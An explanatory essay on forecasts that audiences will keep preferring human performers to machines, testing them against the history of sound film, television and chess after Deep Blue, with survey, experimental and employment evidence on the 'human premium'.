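# Predictions that audiences will always prefer a human performer, and how they have fared

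## What the prediction says and how it can be checked

Performers and craftspeople have competed with machines for more than a century, from player pianos and phonographs to chess computers, animated pop singers, automated telephone lines and now AI systems that write, draw, sing and hold conversations. At almost every stage, someone has predicted that the public would still prefer a human even when a machine could do the work. Musicians, record executives, economists and the heads of AI companies have all made this prediction. Some of these predictions are old enough to check against what audiences later did, and the results bear on how much paid work people will still find as AI improves.

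Tobi Lütke, founder and chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, made a typical version of the prediction in 2018. In Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play*, he noted that chess had grown since IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in 1997. He argued that people admire others who do remarkable things, so "there will always be a demand for outstanding chess players, artists" and anyone else at the edge of human ability. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, went further in April 2026. According to Reality Tea, he told a *Variety* reporter that he expected people to care more about human creators in the future than they do now.

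Nobody can check Lütke's sentence as it stands. "A demand" could mean one collector or a billion listeners, and "always" has no date on it. The claim could mean any of four things:

- (a) Most of the audience stays with human work.
- (b) Buyers pay more for the human version than for a machine version of the same quality.
- (c) Some group of paying customers keeps some humans in business.
- (d) The number of people who earn a living from the work holds up.

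Each reading has its defenders. Lucian Grainge, who runs Universal Music Group, comes close to (a). Northeastern University's *Audiences love music created by humans, but AI can enhance it* (2026) reports his view that audiences want music from a creative human mind. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, defends (b). In an interview reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he said people will pay more for human work when they buy for symbolic reasons, such as to express taste or belonging. Harvey Mason jr., who heads the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, claims little more than (c). Luminate's *Recording Academy CEO Harvey Mason jr. on AI's Future in Music* (2026) reports that he expects AI artists to succeed while some staunch listeners keep to humans. The economist Adam Ozimek argues for something like (d) in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics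 of the Human Touch*. Lütke's wording, which refers to "outstanding" players, commits him only to (c).

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. A town buys 1,000 portraits a year from 40 painters, who each paint 25 and charge $100 per portrait. Then a machine starts making portraits for $5 that nobody can tell from the painters' work. Of the 1,000 customers, 950 switch to the machine. The other 50 like to sit for a person and pay $300 to do it. Two painters can handle those 50 portraits, and each now takes in $7,500 a year, up from $2,500. A paying niche has survived, with a large price premium, so (c) and (b) are true. But 95 percent of the audience has left and 38 painters have lost their trade, so (a) and (d) are false.

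Painters' jobs can also come back while most buyers still choose machine-made portraits. Suppose the $5 price draws in new customers until the town buys 20,000 portraits a year, and painters still have 5 percent of the market. They would sell 1,000 portraits, again enough work for 40 painters.

### The human premium

All four readings concern what audiences want. People often make a different claim alongside them, that machines will never be good enough. Cabral (2026), in *AI will not replace human musicians as it lacks originality*, quotes a version of this claim from Daniel Sennheiser, of the audio company Sennheiser. His argument fails if a machine writes original songs. Lütke's would still hold, since he grants that computers might one day create incredible art in every form and expects people to value it less because a machine made it. *Creative destruction*, by the economists Conlon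 and Schwardmann (2026), treats the two ideas as separate hypotheses. Humans might have better taste, meaning that they know better what other humans will enjoy, or buyers might value human involvement for its own sake.

The human premium is the name for the second of these: the extra liking, money or time that people give to something because a human made or performed it, with quality held equal. A little notation shows what the premium has to do. Let *h* be the premium a particular buyer puts on human work, in dollars. Let *Q* be how much more she would pay for the machine's version than for the human's if she did not know which was which, and let *C* be how much more the human's version costs. She buys from the human only when

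*h* > *Q* + *C*.

*Q* is negative while the human does better work, so the buyer may choose the human even without a premium. Once the machine is both better and cheaper, the premium has to outweigh its combined lead in quality and price. If machines keep improving and their prices keep falling, a premium that stays the same size will therefore win fewer and fewer sales. Whether it will stay the same size is one of the main points in dispute. Puntoni and Altman both think it might grow as machines do more.

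### Five kinds of evidence

A stated preference is what people say in a survey they would choose or pay. It is cheap to collect and can cover products that do not exist yet. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 70 people, mostly students in their twenties and early thirties, whether they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work, and 72.9 percent said yes. The question was yes or no, so it did not measure how much more they would pay. Respondents had also just looked at artworks with visible signs of effort, which the researchers had added to prime them. The result shows that the idea of human work appeals to people, but not how many would actually pay more for it.

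Studies that compare survey answers with real payments find that people say they would pay more than they do. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and put the average overstatement at 21 percent. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, found that hypothetical sums averaged about 3.2 times the real ones. These estimates are too far apart to give a standard discount. The overstatement can also distort comparisons between human and machine work, because Schmidt and Bijmolt found it was larger for specialty goods and more valuable ones, and sellers often present human-made things that way. If a buyer values two vases at $10 each but overstates by 40 percent for the handmade one and 10 percent for the other, the survey will record $14 and $11, a 27 percent premium for the handmade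 vase even though she values them equally.

In a blind test, people judge human and machine work without knowing which is which. The test estimates *Q*, the difference in perceived quality. It is designed to exclude *h*, so a machine's win does not refute Lütke, who already allows for it. Blinding is also imperfect, because people guess who made the work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures and then chose a favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human work 76.6 percent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human work 54.6 percent of the time. People may have assumed that humans made the pictures they liked, or they may have liked pictures more because they thought humans had made them, and the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.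 Blind judgements may therefore already include some of the premium that the test is meant to exclude.

The label effect is the change in people's judgement of the same work when they learn, or believe, that a human or a machine made it. *Know Your Author* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI system wrote two short stories, and the experimenters randomly presented each as written by a human, as written by an AI, or with no author given. Because the words are identical, any difference in the ratings comes from the label. The version with no label also helps to show whether readers mark the AI down or the human up. In Haverals's *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 readers compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by the language model GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or swapped labels.

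Of the five measures, the label effect comes closest to isolating *h*, but it is measured under conditions unlike ordinary life. Readers give ratings without spending anything, and art outside the laboratory rarely has a label people can trust, as Chen and colleagues point out. Even if the label effect in ratings is large, the machine could still win most of the sales if *Q* and *C* are larger.

A revealed preference is what people choose when their own money or time is at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann combined this with the two previous measures in a single market. Participants designed small computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI also designed games on its own. Other participants, and in one of the studies the designers themselves, tried a game and named the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of a plainer one, under a payment rule that rewards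 honest answers. Only some buyers knew who had designed each game. The gap between human and AI games among uninformed buyers estimates *Q*, and the change in that gap among informed buyers estimates *h*. Uninformed buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games and informed buyers 6.0 cents more, which puts the premium at 0.8 cents, well within chance. The experimenters also checked whether buyers were guessing who had made the games. Guessing did not distort the comparison, since buyers gave AI games a 59.3 percent chance of being human work and human games 58.2 percent.

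Sales outside the laboratory rarely isolate the preference for a human performer. Lütke points out that people who can hear every song on their phones still pay for the live show. But a concert ticket also buys a night out, a crowd and loud speakers, so we can't tell from sales how much of the price people pay for the human on stage. Evidence against the prediction has the same problem. If listeners move from concerts to recordings, price and convenience may be the whole reason. And if customers don't know that a machine made a song, their choice doesn't show whether they wanted a human.

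Employment, the number of people who do the work for pay, is the only one of the five that bears directly on reading (d), but it needs careful interpretation. Ozimek counts more than 200,000 employed musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time back to 1850. A reader commented on his essay that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only about two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many per head. Both can be true, so a prediction about jobs has to specify whether it means the total or the number per head. Sources also count different things. Ozimek notes that one American survey finds 2.3 million waiting jobs and another 1.9 million waiters, partly because some people hold two such jobs. A head count also leaves out pay. The economist Philip Trammell observes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in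 the long run?* (2026) that a few top entertainers could keep labour's share of national income from vanishing while everyone else's wages shrank as a share of it. Finally, a job count does not show why the jobs exist. Rising incomes, a growing population or a machine that does not yet work well can all keep people employed without any human premium.

### When the audience has no vote

Audiences often don't get to choose between a human performer and a replacement. A theatre, platform or company replaces its human workers and offers the public the result, a practice referred to here as supplier switching. Cinema musicians are the standard example. When films gained recorded sound in the late 1920s, theatre operators decided whether to keep an orchestra, and filmgoers usually could not pay to see the same film with live musicians.

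Switching away from live performers can go against what most of the audience wants. In an invented example, a cinema has 300 patrons and one showing a night. All of them will pay 50 cents for the film, and 180 would pay another 30 cents to hear it with a live band, which costs the owner $40. Without the band he takes in $150. With the band and the old price he clears $110. If he raises the ticket to 80 cents, only the 180 come, and he clears $104. So he dismisses the band, although three in five patrons wanted it and together valued it at $54, more than it cost. All 300 keep coming, so ticket sales don't show that most of them preferred the band.

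Full houses after a switch and the musicians' lost jobs are therefore both weak evidence that people do not care. Better evidence comes from places that offer both options. At the Olive Garden restaurant chain, according to Ozimek, diners can order and pay on a tablet at the table and still have a waiter, so their choices are evidence of what they prefer. Whether a rival that keeps its human staff gains or loses customers is nearly as useful. Suppliers can also keep human staff when customers are indifferent, for instance because of a union contract, so keeping them does not show a preference either.

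### The opposite error

Some people have predicted the reverse, that the public will lose interest in human work once machines do it better. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls doomsday predictions about chess, especially after he lost to Deep Blue. In AXIS's *How we live with AI as a "neighbor"*, Altman remembers his father's reaction to the match: "Chess is finished. No one will ever be interested in it again."

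That forecast is as vague as Lütke's and needs to be made precise in the same way. Taken literally, "no one" contradicts (c), and one small club with paying members is enough to refute it. A pessimist who means that most of the audience will leave, or that most professionals will lose their living, is denying (a) or (d) and has a much better chance of being right. Holding the optimist to (a) and the pessimist to "no one" would be unfair, as would the reverse.

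A case tests the prediction only when the machine's work is good enough and cheap enough to give the public, or the supplier, a real alternative. Until then, human performers survive mostly because of the machine's faults. Even once the alternative exists, tastes and business arrangements may take decades to settle, so defenders of a forecast without a date can always say that its time has not yet come.

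## Recorded music, sound film and television, 1906 to the 1950s

John Philip Sousa, the American bandmaster and composer of marches, thought machine music had no soul but expected people to choose it anyway. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, one of the best-known early warnings about mechanical music, Sousa (1906) predicted that player pianos and phonographs would take over music in the home because listening to them took no practice. Children would lose interest in learning an instrument until "the amateur disappears entirely", and most music teachers would lose their trade. Village bands and dance orchestras would also disappear, leaving only machines and professional performers.

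Sousa admitted that he had money at stake. American composers then earned nothing when companies sold recordings or piano rolls of their work, and Congress was considering a bill to change that. According to *John Philip Sousa and 'The Menace of Mechanical Music'*, his article was part of a campaign for the bill, and his own band recorded a great deal. His forecast about amateurs was at least exaggerated. In 1931 the American Federation of Musicians, the main musicians' union in the United States and Canada, had about 140,000 members, and about 80,000 of them did not make their whole living from music. These part-time players were not the parlour pianists Sousa had in mind, but they had not disappeared.

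The union's president, Joseph Weber, made the opposite forecast a generation later, when sound film arrived. In 1928 about a third of the union's 60,000 full-time professionals worked in theatres. Most of these jobs existed because silent films needed live accompaniment, and sound film was about to remove them. Weber (1931) recalled in *President Weber's Annual Report* that barely a tenth of the union's professionals had worked in theatres before the film industry grew up.

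In October 1929 the union bought advertisements in some 600 newspapers. TIME described the first one, in which a robot plucked a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The next year the union founded the Music Defense League and asked readers to join by mailing in a coupon. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts the League's spending at over $500,000, and Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* estimates that the campaign had cost $1.1 million by the end of 1931.

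Weber told *Modern Mechanix* magazine in March 1931 that "the public will tire of mechanical music and will want the real thing". This forecast was specific enough to check, unlike Lütke's sentence about chess players and artists. According to *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, Weber had assured his members that their hardships would last only a year or so before the industry returned to "the human element". In his June 1931 report he wrote that the novelty of talking pictures had worn off, so theatre companies would have to offer live performers again and would re-employ musicians.

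Others thought he was wrong at the time. Walter Damrosch, a well-known conductor who worked for the National Broadcasting Company, told musicians that their fight was as futile as the hand weavers' resistance to machines. He expected recorded and broadcast music to teach Americans to love fine music, which would lead smaller cities to found orchestras. Film companies made a similar argument in Exhibitors Herald-World's *Charge That Sound Dehumanizes Music Is Answered by Industry* (1929), predicting larger concert audiences. A Montana newspaper from 1930, quoted by Black Gate, predicted that people would go on choosing mechanical music because it was cheap and reached isolated towns.

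### Half the jobs in two years

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) used the union's accounts to count the losses among theatre musicians. Members who worked in theatres paid 2 percent of their income into a defence fund. The number paying fell by about half in two years, from 19,780 in the fiscal year 1928–29 to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 in 1930–31. The Bureau gave the loss as 9,885, but the difference between its own figures is 9,985. In New York City, the number of theatre musicians fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

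Over the same period, the number of theatres with sound equipment rose from 1,300 at the start of 1929 to 13,128, out of 21,993, at the start of 1931. Most of these theatres showed only films. They had each employed one to seven musicians, whom they dismissed once the soundtrack supplied the music. The grandest theatres, such as the Roxy in New York, kept orchestras of 50 to 75 players, who gave concerts and accompanied vaudeville, the variety shows that ran between films.

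The Depression began during the switch to sound film, so some of the musicians' job losses might have happened without sound. *Boom to Bust* calls the effects of sound and the 1929 crash on the film studios "inextricably linked". In Britain, the Minister of Labour told Parliament that 4,478 musicians were registered as wholly unemployed, and that she could not say how many had lost their jobs to talking films (Hansard, 1931).

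The American evidence is better, and it suggests that theatre musicians lost their jobs mainly because of sound film. In a dispatch dated October 29, 1929, the day of the worst stock market crash, Exhibitors Herald-World reported that theatres had already dropped 5,000 musicians. In July the general manager of the Fox studio had said that theatres were doing 30 percent more business than in 1928. The Depression mattered more later, mostly to musicians who had kept their jobs when sound arrived. By 1931 attendance was falling and theatre owners were cutting vaudeville to save money, which also put its orchestras out of work.

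In a follow-up that November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) tried to see the effect of sound more or less on its own by studying Washington, D.C. Every cinema there had installed sound, and the Bureau believed the Depression had hurt the city less than any other of its size. Cinemas for white audiences had employed 178 musicians, including 8 relief players, and cut 108 of them, or 61 percent. Cinemas for Black audiences cut 21 of 23. The three largest theatres, which still put on stage shows, kept 61 of their 78 musicians, while the five large downtown houses that showed only films kept 8 of 58. This is not a controlled comparison, because there was no comparable city without sound. But Washington lost a larger share of its theatre musicians than the country as a whole despite its apparently milder Depression, which is hard to explain if the Depression was the main cause.

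Musicians kept or lost these jobs depending on what their union could negotiate, regardless of what audiences preferred. In Washington, all the cinemas had changed to sound by the middle of 1930, but the musicians' jobs all ended together that October, when a new contract between the union local and the theatre owners took effect. In St. Louis, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), musicians went on strike in 1927 and won seven weeks' full pay without playing a note, because the films already had sound.

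Displaced musicians had trouble finding other work. The Bureau tried to trace 101 of them in Washington. Eleven had found full-time jobs in music, 19 had part-time ones, 21 had changed occupation, 20 had left the city, and 22 had no work. The Bureau could not trace the other eight. Radio stations were hiring, and one in Washington paid local musicians $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931, up from $3,895 in all of 1929. But Weber estimated that only 500 to 600 musicians nationwide earned a living from broadcasting. The sound studios also needed few players. According to one of the union's advertisements, 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied the music for thousands of theatres.

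### Why the League's members did not help

The League did well by its own measure. In March 1930 the union announced that 1,785,229 people had joined in sixty days, and by 1932 Weber was claiming three million. Signing a coupon took almost no effort, so these numbers are a very weak form of stated preference. They were also small beside the film audience. Allegro, following the historian Robin Kelley, puts weekly cinema attendance at 50 million in 1926 and 90 million in 1930, while Weber's figure was 16 million. The first wave of sign-ups amounted to one person for every fifty weekly tickets if attendance was 90 million, or one for every nine if it was 16 million.

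A theatre owner had little reason to care about the coupons unless the people who signed them stopped buying tickets. According to Allegro, sound equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, paid once, while a 15-piece orchestra cost nearly $50,000 a year, so an owner who dismissed the orchestra could recover the cost in two to four months. A small cinema that dismissed a single organist would recover it in two to four years, at the $75 to $90 a week that Washington theatres paid.

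By 1931 nearly every major American film had a sound version, so filmgoers who loved live music could rarely get it with new pictures. In many small towns the change may not have felt like a loss. Black Gate quotes one newspaper that judged the recorded music as good as anything most local orchestras had played. Recordings used skilled players and were cheaper than hiring a few local musicians, so both *Q* and *C* in the condition *h* > *Q* + *C* favoured the machine. Live music lasted longer in the great city theatres, which had much better orchestras.

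Weber wrote in his 1931 report that a boycott "would have fallen flat", because no appeal on behalf of workers replaced by a machine would keep people away. He wanted instead to persuade the public that it was being cheated, and he believed he had succeeded. As evidence, he noted that studios had cut back sharply on filmed musical shows and that songwriters were leaving Hollywood. But audiences can grow bored with film musicals without wanting an orchestra back in the pit. He also blamed falling ticket sales on fading interest in the talkies, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics traced the theatres' troubles to the Depression.

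Some early signs supported Weber. In August 1931 the union's journal, International Musician (1931), reprinted an article from the trade paper *Billboard* reporting that audiences were gradually returning to live acts. Black Gate reports that vaudeville, as cheap entertainment, had brought some jobs back by 1932. The recovery did not last, or was too small to matter. In 1936 the New York local, by then tired of publicity campaigns, called for a boycott of neighbourhood theatres that employed no musicians. Close to 5,000 people came to the opening rally. The local printed 50,000 buttons and picketed through the winter, but got no concrete results. It ended the strike in July 1937, about eight years after Weber had promised that things would return to normal in one or two years.

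### Film actors and projectionists

Sound helped some other workers in the industry, projectionists most of all. In most unionised theatres, two licensed operators replaced one operator and a boy helper. The large theatre chains claimed that they had added more projectionists than the 10,000 musicians who had lost their jobs, but Washington's figures don't support this. Its white theatres had 69 operators and 34 assistants before sound and 107 operators afterwards, a gain of four people. Pay changed more, with the assistants going from about $15 a week to at least $40. The musicians didn't benefit, because their union and the projectionists' union had no arrangement for moving people from the pit to the projection booth.

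Films still used actors after sound arrived, but many silent-film actors could not adapt to speaking parts. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, found that careers ended much more often during the change to sound, among minor actors as well as stars. In a conference version of the paper, Hanssen analysed nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940 and estimated the chance that a working actor would drop out in a given period. That chance was 30 to 50 percent lower in the silent era than during the transition, but only 10 percent lower than during the transition once sound was established.

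Film acting had permanently become a less secure career, but the number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially, partly because sound made films more popular. A forecast that film acting would survive would have been right, but it would not have reassured actors whose careers ended because of their voices.

### Television

The best measurement of how a new medium affects live performers comes from television. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) used the spread of American stations in the 1940s and 1950s to test a 1981 theory by the economist Sherwin Rosen. Rosen argued that when technology lets one performer reach a much larger audience, the best performers gain a great deal and most others lose.

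In Koenig's version of the model, a show's revenue depends on the performer's talent times the size of the stage, with that product raised to a power that reflects how easily shows can grow. Suppose the product is 100 for a star on a big stage and 4 for an ordinary performer on a small one. If the power is one half, the shows earn 10 and 2. If new technology raises the power to 1, they earn 100 and 4, so the star's show goes from earning five times as much to earning twenty-five times as much. In the full model, stars also draw customers away from lesser performers, which lowers their pay and drives some of them out of the business.

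Three features of early television made the theory testable. First, stations had to film most shows live near their own antenna, so a new station gave local entertainers a bigger audience. Successful performers had typically played to a few hundred people at a time before television, and a local broadcast reached at least ten times as many. Second, the government decided where stations opened using fixed characteristics such as population, so a station's arrival did not depend on whether local show business was booming. Third, the Federal Communications Commission discovered an error in its model of signal interference in 1948 and stopped issuing licences for four years, which left places that were next in line without a station.

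Koenig compared 722 local labour markets using census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. His method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in places that did not get a television station from the change in places that did. In an invented example, if the share of entertainers with very high pay rose from 4 to 9 percent in places that got a station and from 4 to 5 percent elsewhere, he would attribute 4 of the 5 points to television.

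A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers in the top 1 percent of all American earners, from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose about half as much in proportional terms, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Fewer entertainers had earnings between the 25th and 90th percentiles, and more were in low-paid work. In areas that could receive a television signal, total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent, though the data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 1 percent to a little over 20 percent.

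The checks on the result are strong. Where the licence freeze had blocked a station, neither the share of top-earning entertainers nor employment changed. Doctors, engineers and managers in station cities saw no similar jump in top pay. The effect also faded after videotape, introduced in 1956, let studios record shows and send them everywhere. Local filming declined, and by 1970 the station cities no longer had more top-earning entertainers than other places. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, failed to win a national audience and reportedly went back to giving piano lessons and playing at shopping mall openings.

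Koenig matched a list of 1950 television stars to their 1940 census records and found that about 60 percent had already been in the top tenth of earners. In *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), an American Economic Association article, he explained that two mediocre comedians are a poor substitute for one good show. Audiences cared much more about which person they watched than about having that person in the room.

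### What survived, and at what scale

Live theatre declined when audiences could choose film instead. In 1919 the Broadway producer David Belasco wrote that motion pictures did not threaten real drama. The number of US theatre buildings where a touring company could perform a play fell from 1,500 in 1917 to fewer than 500 in 1927, before sound arrived. Sound then worsened the decline, and the number of resident drama companies fell from 140 in 1929 to 80 at the end of 1930. When the actress Ethel Barrymore toured 66 cities in 1931, only 28 of her venues had been built as playhouses, and 15 of those had become cinemas. Vaudeville had nearly 1,000 theatres in 1922, and by 1931 its only top-rank house was the Palace in New York.

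These figures count against reading (a), that most of the audience stays with human performers. Price explains much of the shift, since three to five films cost about as much as one play. Reading (b), that audiences pay more for the human version at equal quality, is harder to judge. Audiences in New York and on Barrymore's tour paid several times the price of a film ticket to see live actors, but the plays differed from the films in more than being live. Unlike today's AI-made songs, every film and record of the period captured a human performance, so audiences were choosing between live and recorded human performers.

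Reading (c), a paying niche, holds. Plays continued in New York, the largest cinemas kept their orchestras for some years, and broadcasters hired a few hundred musicians. Symphony orchestras also survived, but Weber pointed out that they had always depended on rich donors, so they are weak evidence of what audiences would pay for. Weber had wrongly forecast much more than a niche.

On reading (d), the number of people who earn a living from the work, the result depends on which performers we count. Cinema musicians lost about half their jobs in two years and did not get them back, while the number of film actors grew. For performers as a whole, Koenig's census figures for 1920 to 1970 show an average of about 49 entertainers per 100,000 Americans, compared with 468 people in other leisure jobs such as bars and restaurants. The number of entertainers also grew more slowly. Musicians have become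 scarcer per head since 1900, despite Ozimek's record total.

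## Chess and go after the machines won, 1997 to 2026

Chess fans could choose between human and machine players, whereas cinema owners replaced their musicians without asking the audience. Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in May 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5. By 2010, according to Kasparov, a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title. Anyone can now watch or play an opponent far better than any human, for little or no money. If people cared only about the quality of the moves, human chess should have lost its audience.

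### What people forecast in 1997

Most of the alarm in 1997 was about human dignity, and little of it was about how many people would play or watch chess. *Newsweek*'s editors billed the match as "The Brain's Last Stand". The columnist Charles Krauthammer headed his article "Be Afraid" and compared Deep Blue to an ape that had just made its first arrow, as Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that computers' progress was taking away from the complexity of human beings.

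The forecasts about the game itself are known mostly from later recollections, including Kasparov's memory of doomsday scenarios and Sam Altman's memory of his father. Morris (2016) wrote in *How Computers Made Humans Better at Chess* that commentators before the match thought a loss would diminish chess as a pursuit. Edmonds (2018) wrote in *Escaping checkmate* that the game's survival had been in question because computers threatened to take away its mystery. All these accounts date from after chess had visibly survived, when a gloomy consensus made a better story, so they may overstate how common the prediction was.

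Nobody seems to have predicted before Deep Blue's 1997 match that a computer's victory would help chess grow. The psychologist Christopher Chabris, who had edited the *American Chess Journal*, came closest, ten days after the match. *Brave New Chess World* announced an "exciting new era" and described the game as already more popular than ever, especially among the young, but did not predict further growth. Chabris did predict that only politics, prejudice or IBM's own reluctance could keep Deep Blue out of international competition. IBM soon closed the project, and the world championship remained a contest between people.

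Others were calm without being optimistic about chess. The computer engineer Daniel Hillis wrote that being the best at chess had turned out not to be so central to being human, and that life would go on. Lütke wrote when chess was already growing, so its growth up to then can't count as a success for his prediction.

### A slow decade and then a boom

Interest in chess from sponsors and the general public suffered after the 1997 match, according to ChessTech's *Deep Blue anniversary quasi unnoticed* (2022), which gives no figures. The evidence of growth begins about a decade later. Lütke's essay in Quartz cites World Chess Federation data showing that the number of active professional players nearly doubled between 2009 and 2014, while the number of open tournaments rose 37 percent. The federation also rates amateurs, so the count of professionals probably includes some of them.

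The best long-term data come from Chess.com, the largest chess site. The company's *Chess Stats* (2025) lists one million registered members in 2010, 10 million in 2014, 100 million in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Membership passed 250 million early in 2026.

The usual explanations for the boom have little to do with strong chess computers. Lockdowns kept people at home in 2020, and that autumn Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess prodigy. Live streaming turned players into entertainers. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) credits later growth partly to the Indian player Gukesh Dommaraju, who became the youngest world champion in 2024, and to a Netflix documentary about Judit Polgar. It also mentions chess's debut at the Esports World Cup in 2025, where Magnus Carlsen won the $250,000 first prize.

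These events came at least 23 years after Deep Blue's victory, which did not prevent the boom but probably did not cause it either. Computers may have helped indirectly, since a running evaluation lets a beginner see who is winning.

By the end of March 2026, Chess.com had more than 252 million members and an average of 9.7 million daily active users, according to *The Board Report* (Chess.com, 2026). Only about one member in 26 was active on an average day, so the membership total greatly exaggerates how many people play regularly. Daily use had grown 17.7 percent in a year. On February 17, 2026, members played 23,035,551 games, a count that includes only games between two humans, according to the company's *State of Chess*. Some of the site's growth may come from players who used to meet in clubs or on other sites, so the game as a whole may have grown more slowly.

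Much of this boom is in playing, but Lütke predicted a demand for outstanding players, and casual games are not evidence that the public will pay for champions. In the first quarter of 2026, people watched 3.9 million hours of Chess.com's event broadcasts, or about 24 minutes per daily user over three months. This figure understates the audience because it leaves out the many hours people spend watching independent streamers. Readership of the site's chess news fell 61.8 percent from a year earlier, although the number of games rose.

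### Why people watch weaker players

Human championships draw large audiences. Chess.com's Twitch broadcast of a 136-move game between Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi in the 2021 title match had 1.8 million views, and the tiebreaks of the 2023 championship had 2.13 million on YouTube. In November 2026, Gukesh met Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan in Geneva for the title. Euronews' *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026) covered the match as a culture story, and ChessBase's *World Chess Championship* (2026) found considerable interest outside the chess press. Several of those articles discussed why human chess still matters in the age of AI.

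Chess programs, known as engines, play in their own tournaments, at a much higher standard than people do. Edmonds put the engine Stockfish at about 3,400 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while Carlsen was a little above 2,800. Even a 200-point lead means that the stronger player scores about three points in four. In January 2023 a member of a computer-chess forum, in the thread *'Mittens ChessBot' (Chess.com) Stuns Chessworld* (2023), wished that the big streamers would comment on more engine games. Audience figures for these games are hard to find, so how much smaller their audiences are is unknown. But every event that Chess.com lists among its most watched broadcasts was a contest between people, although the company also runs an engine championship.

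Human players can draw large audiences without being among the strongest. One day of PogChamps, a tournament for internet celebrities who were mostly beginners, had 1.9 million views on Twitch. A 2021 match between Levy Rozman and Eric Rosen, popular streamers who rank below grandmaster, had 2.09 million views on YouTube, almost as many as the 2023 championship tiebreaks. Viewers follow people they know, and they want to find out who will win.

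A machine can also draw a crowd when a human has something to lose against it. Millions followed IBM's 1997 webcast of Garry Kasparov's chess match against Deep Blue. In 2016 more than 200 million people watched the program AlphaGo play the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at go, according to a New York Times interview with Lee, reprinted in The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*. Sponsors left once the result was no longer in doubt. Kasparov recalls that chess computing projects around the world lost their funding after IBM had its publicity.

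Edmonds argues that spectators want human players because of their flaws, and that they enjoy rivalries, changes of form and clashes of style. Defenders of human chess often add that people still run races although cars are faster. The philosopher John Searle made much the same point to reporters in 1997. Kasparov calls the comparison spurious, since cars don't help anyone run faster while computers have changed how people play chess. His objection is about players, so it doesn't refute the point about spectators, who don't watch a sprint to find the quickest way to cover 100 metres.

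A contest between people is a human-intrinsic good, Trammell's term for a good that by definition includes a human's involvement. Engines play better moves than Gukesh or Sindarov, but they can't supply a match between the two. Organisers reinforce this by keeping engines out of human events and banning phones from the hall. In 2015, the Georgian champion, Gaioz Nigalidze, received a three-year ban after officials in Dubai found a phone hidden in a toilet cubicle he had been visiting.

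Online players also care about the difference. Chess.com closed 105,984 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules in January 2023, according to the company's *Server Trouble And The End Of Mittens?* (2023). Players who secretly copy an engine's moves give their opponents a stronger game, but the opponents still feel cheated, partly because they thought they were playing on equal terms.

### Playing against bots

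Many people also enjoy playing opponents they know are machines. On January 1, 2023, Chess.com released five cat bots, computer opponents with names, pictures and scripted remarks. One of them, a kitten called Mittens, had a listed rating of 1 but was as strong as the engine Komodo at full power, and its remarks taunted opponents as they lost. According to the site's page on Mittens, people played it almost 40 million times that month. The five cats together had 120 million games, or 132.5 million including a later bot based on the horror-film doll M3GAN.

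KSL's *Chess bot Mittens has the snark and the game*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Chess.com was on track for more than 850 million games in January. Given the numbers above, the cats and the doll accounted for roughly 16 percent of games if that total included bot games, or 13 percent of about 980 million if it didn't. The site also had more than 100 other bots, so the share for all bots was higher.

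It is less clear whether Mittens brought in new players. Chess.com partly blamed her for its server failures, according to The Independent's *'Psycho' AI bot crashes Chess.com and drives record users to chess site* (2023). But the company also said traffic had nearly doubled since the start of December, so some of the rise may have come before she was released. GamesRadar+'s *Adorable cat bot credited with a huge spike in players* describes her as only a favourite among several theories.

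Chess.com's published figures do not give a reliable share of bot games for 2026. The company reported 2.6 billion "total games" for the first quarter, or about 28.9 million a day. Subtracting the 23.0 million human games played on February 17 leaves 5.9 million, which would make the bot share about 20 percent. But the company does not say whether the quarterly total includes bot games, and February 17 was a single day that it chose to publicise.

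The total seems to cover more than ordinary games between members. It had grown 14.5 percent in a year, which implies about 25 million games a day in early 2025, but the company put a typical day that year at 15 to 20 million. Bot games could explain the difference, but another kind of game could too, so the 20 percent is only a guess.

Even at 20 percent, four games in five would be between people. This is better evidence of a preference than most concert or cinema sales, because the price and the waiting time are about the same for both opponents. PC Gamer's *'Honestly, this sucks,' says Chess.com as its servers can't keep up* (2023) pointed out that a quick game against another human is only ever seconds away. In the condition *h* > *Q* + *C*, *C* is therefore close to zero. But games against people also count towards a player's rating, and some would choose them for that reason alone.

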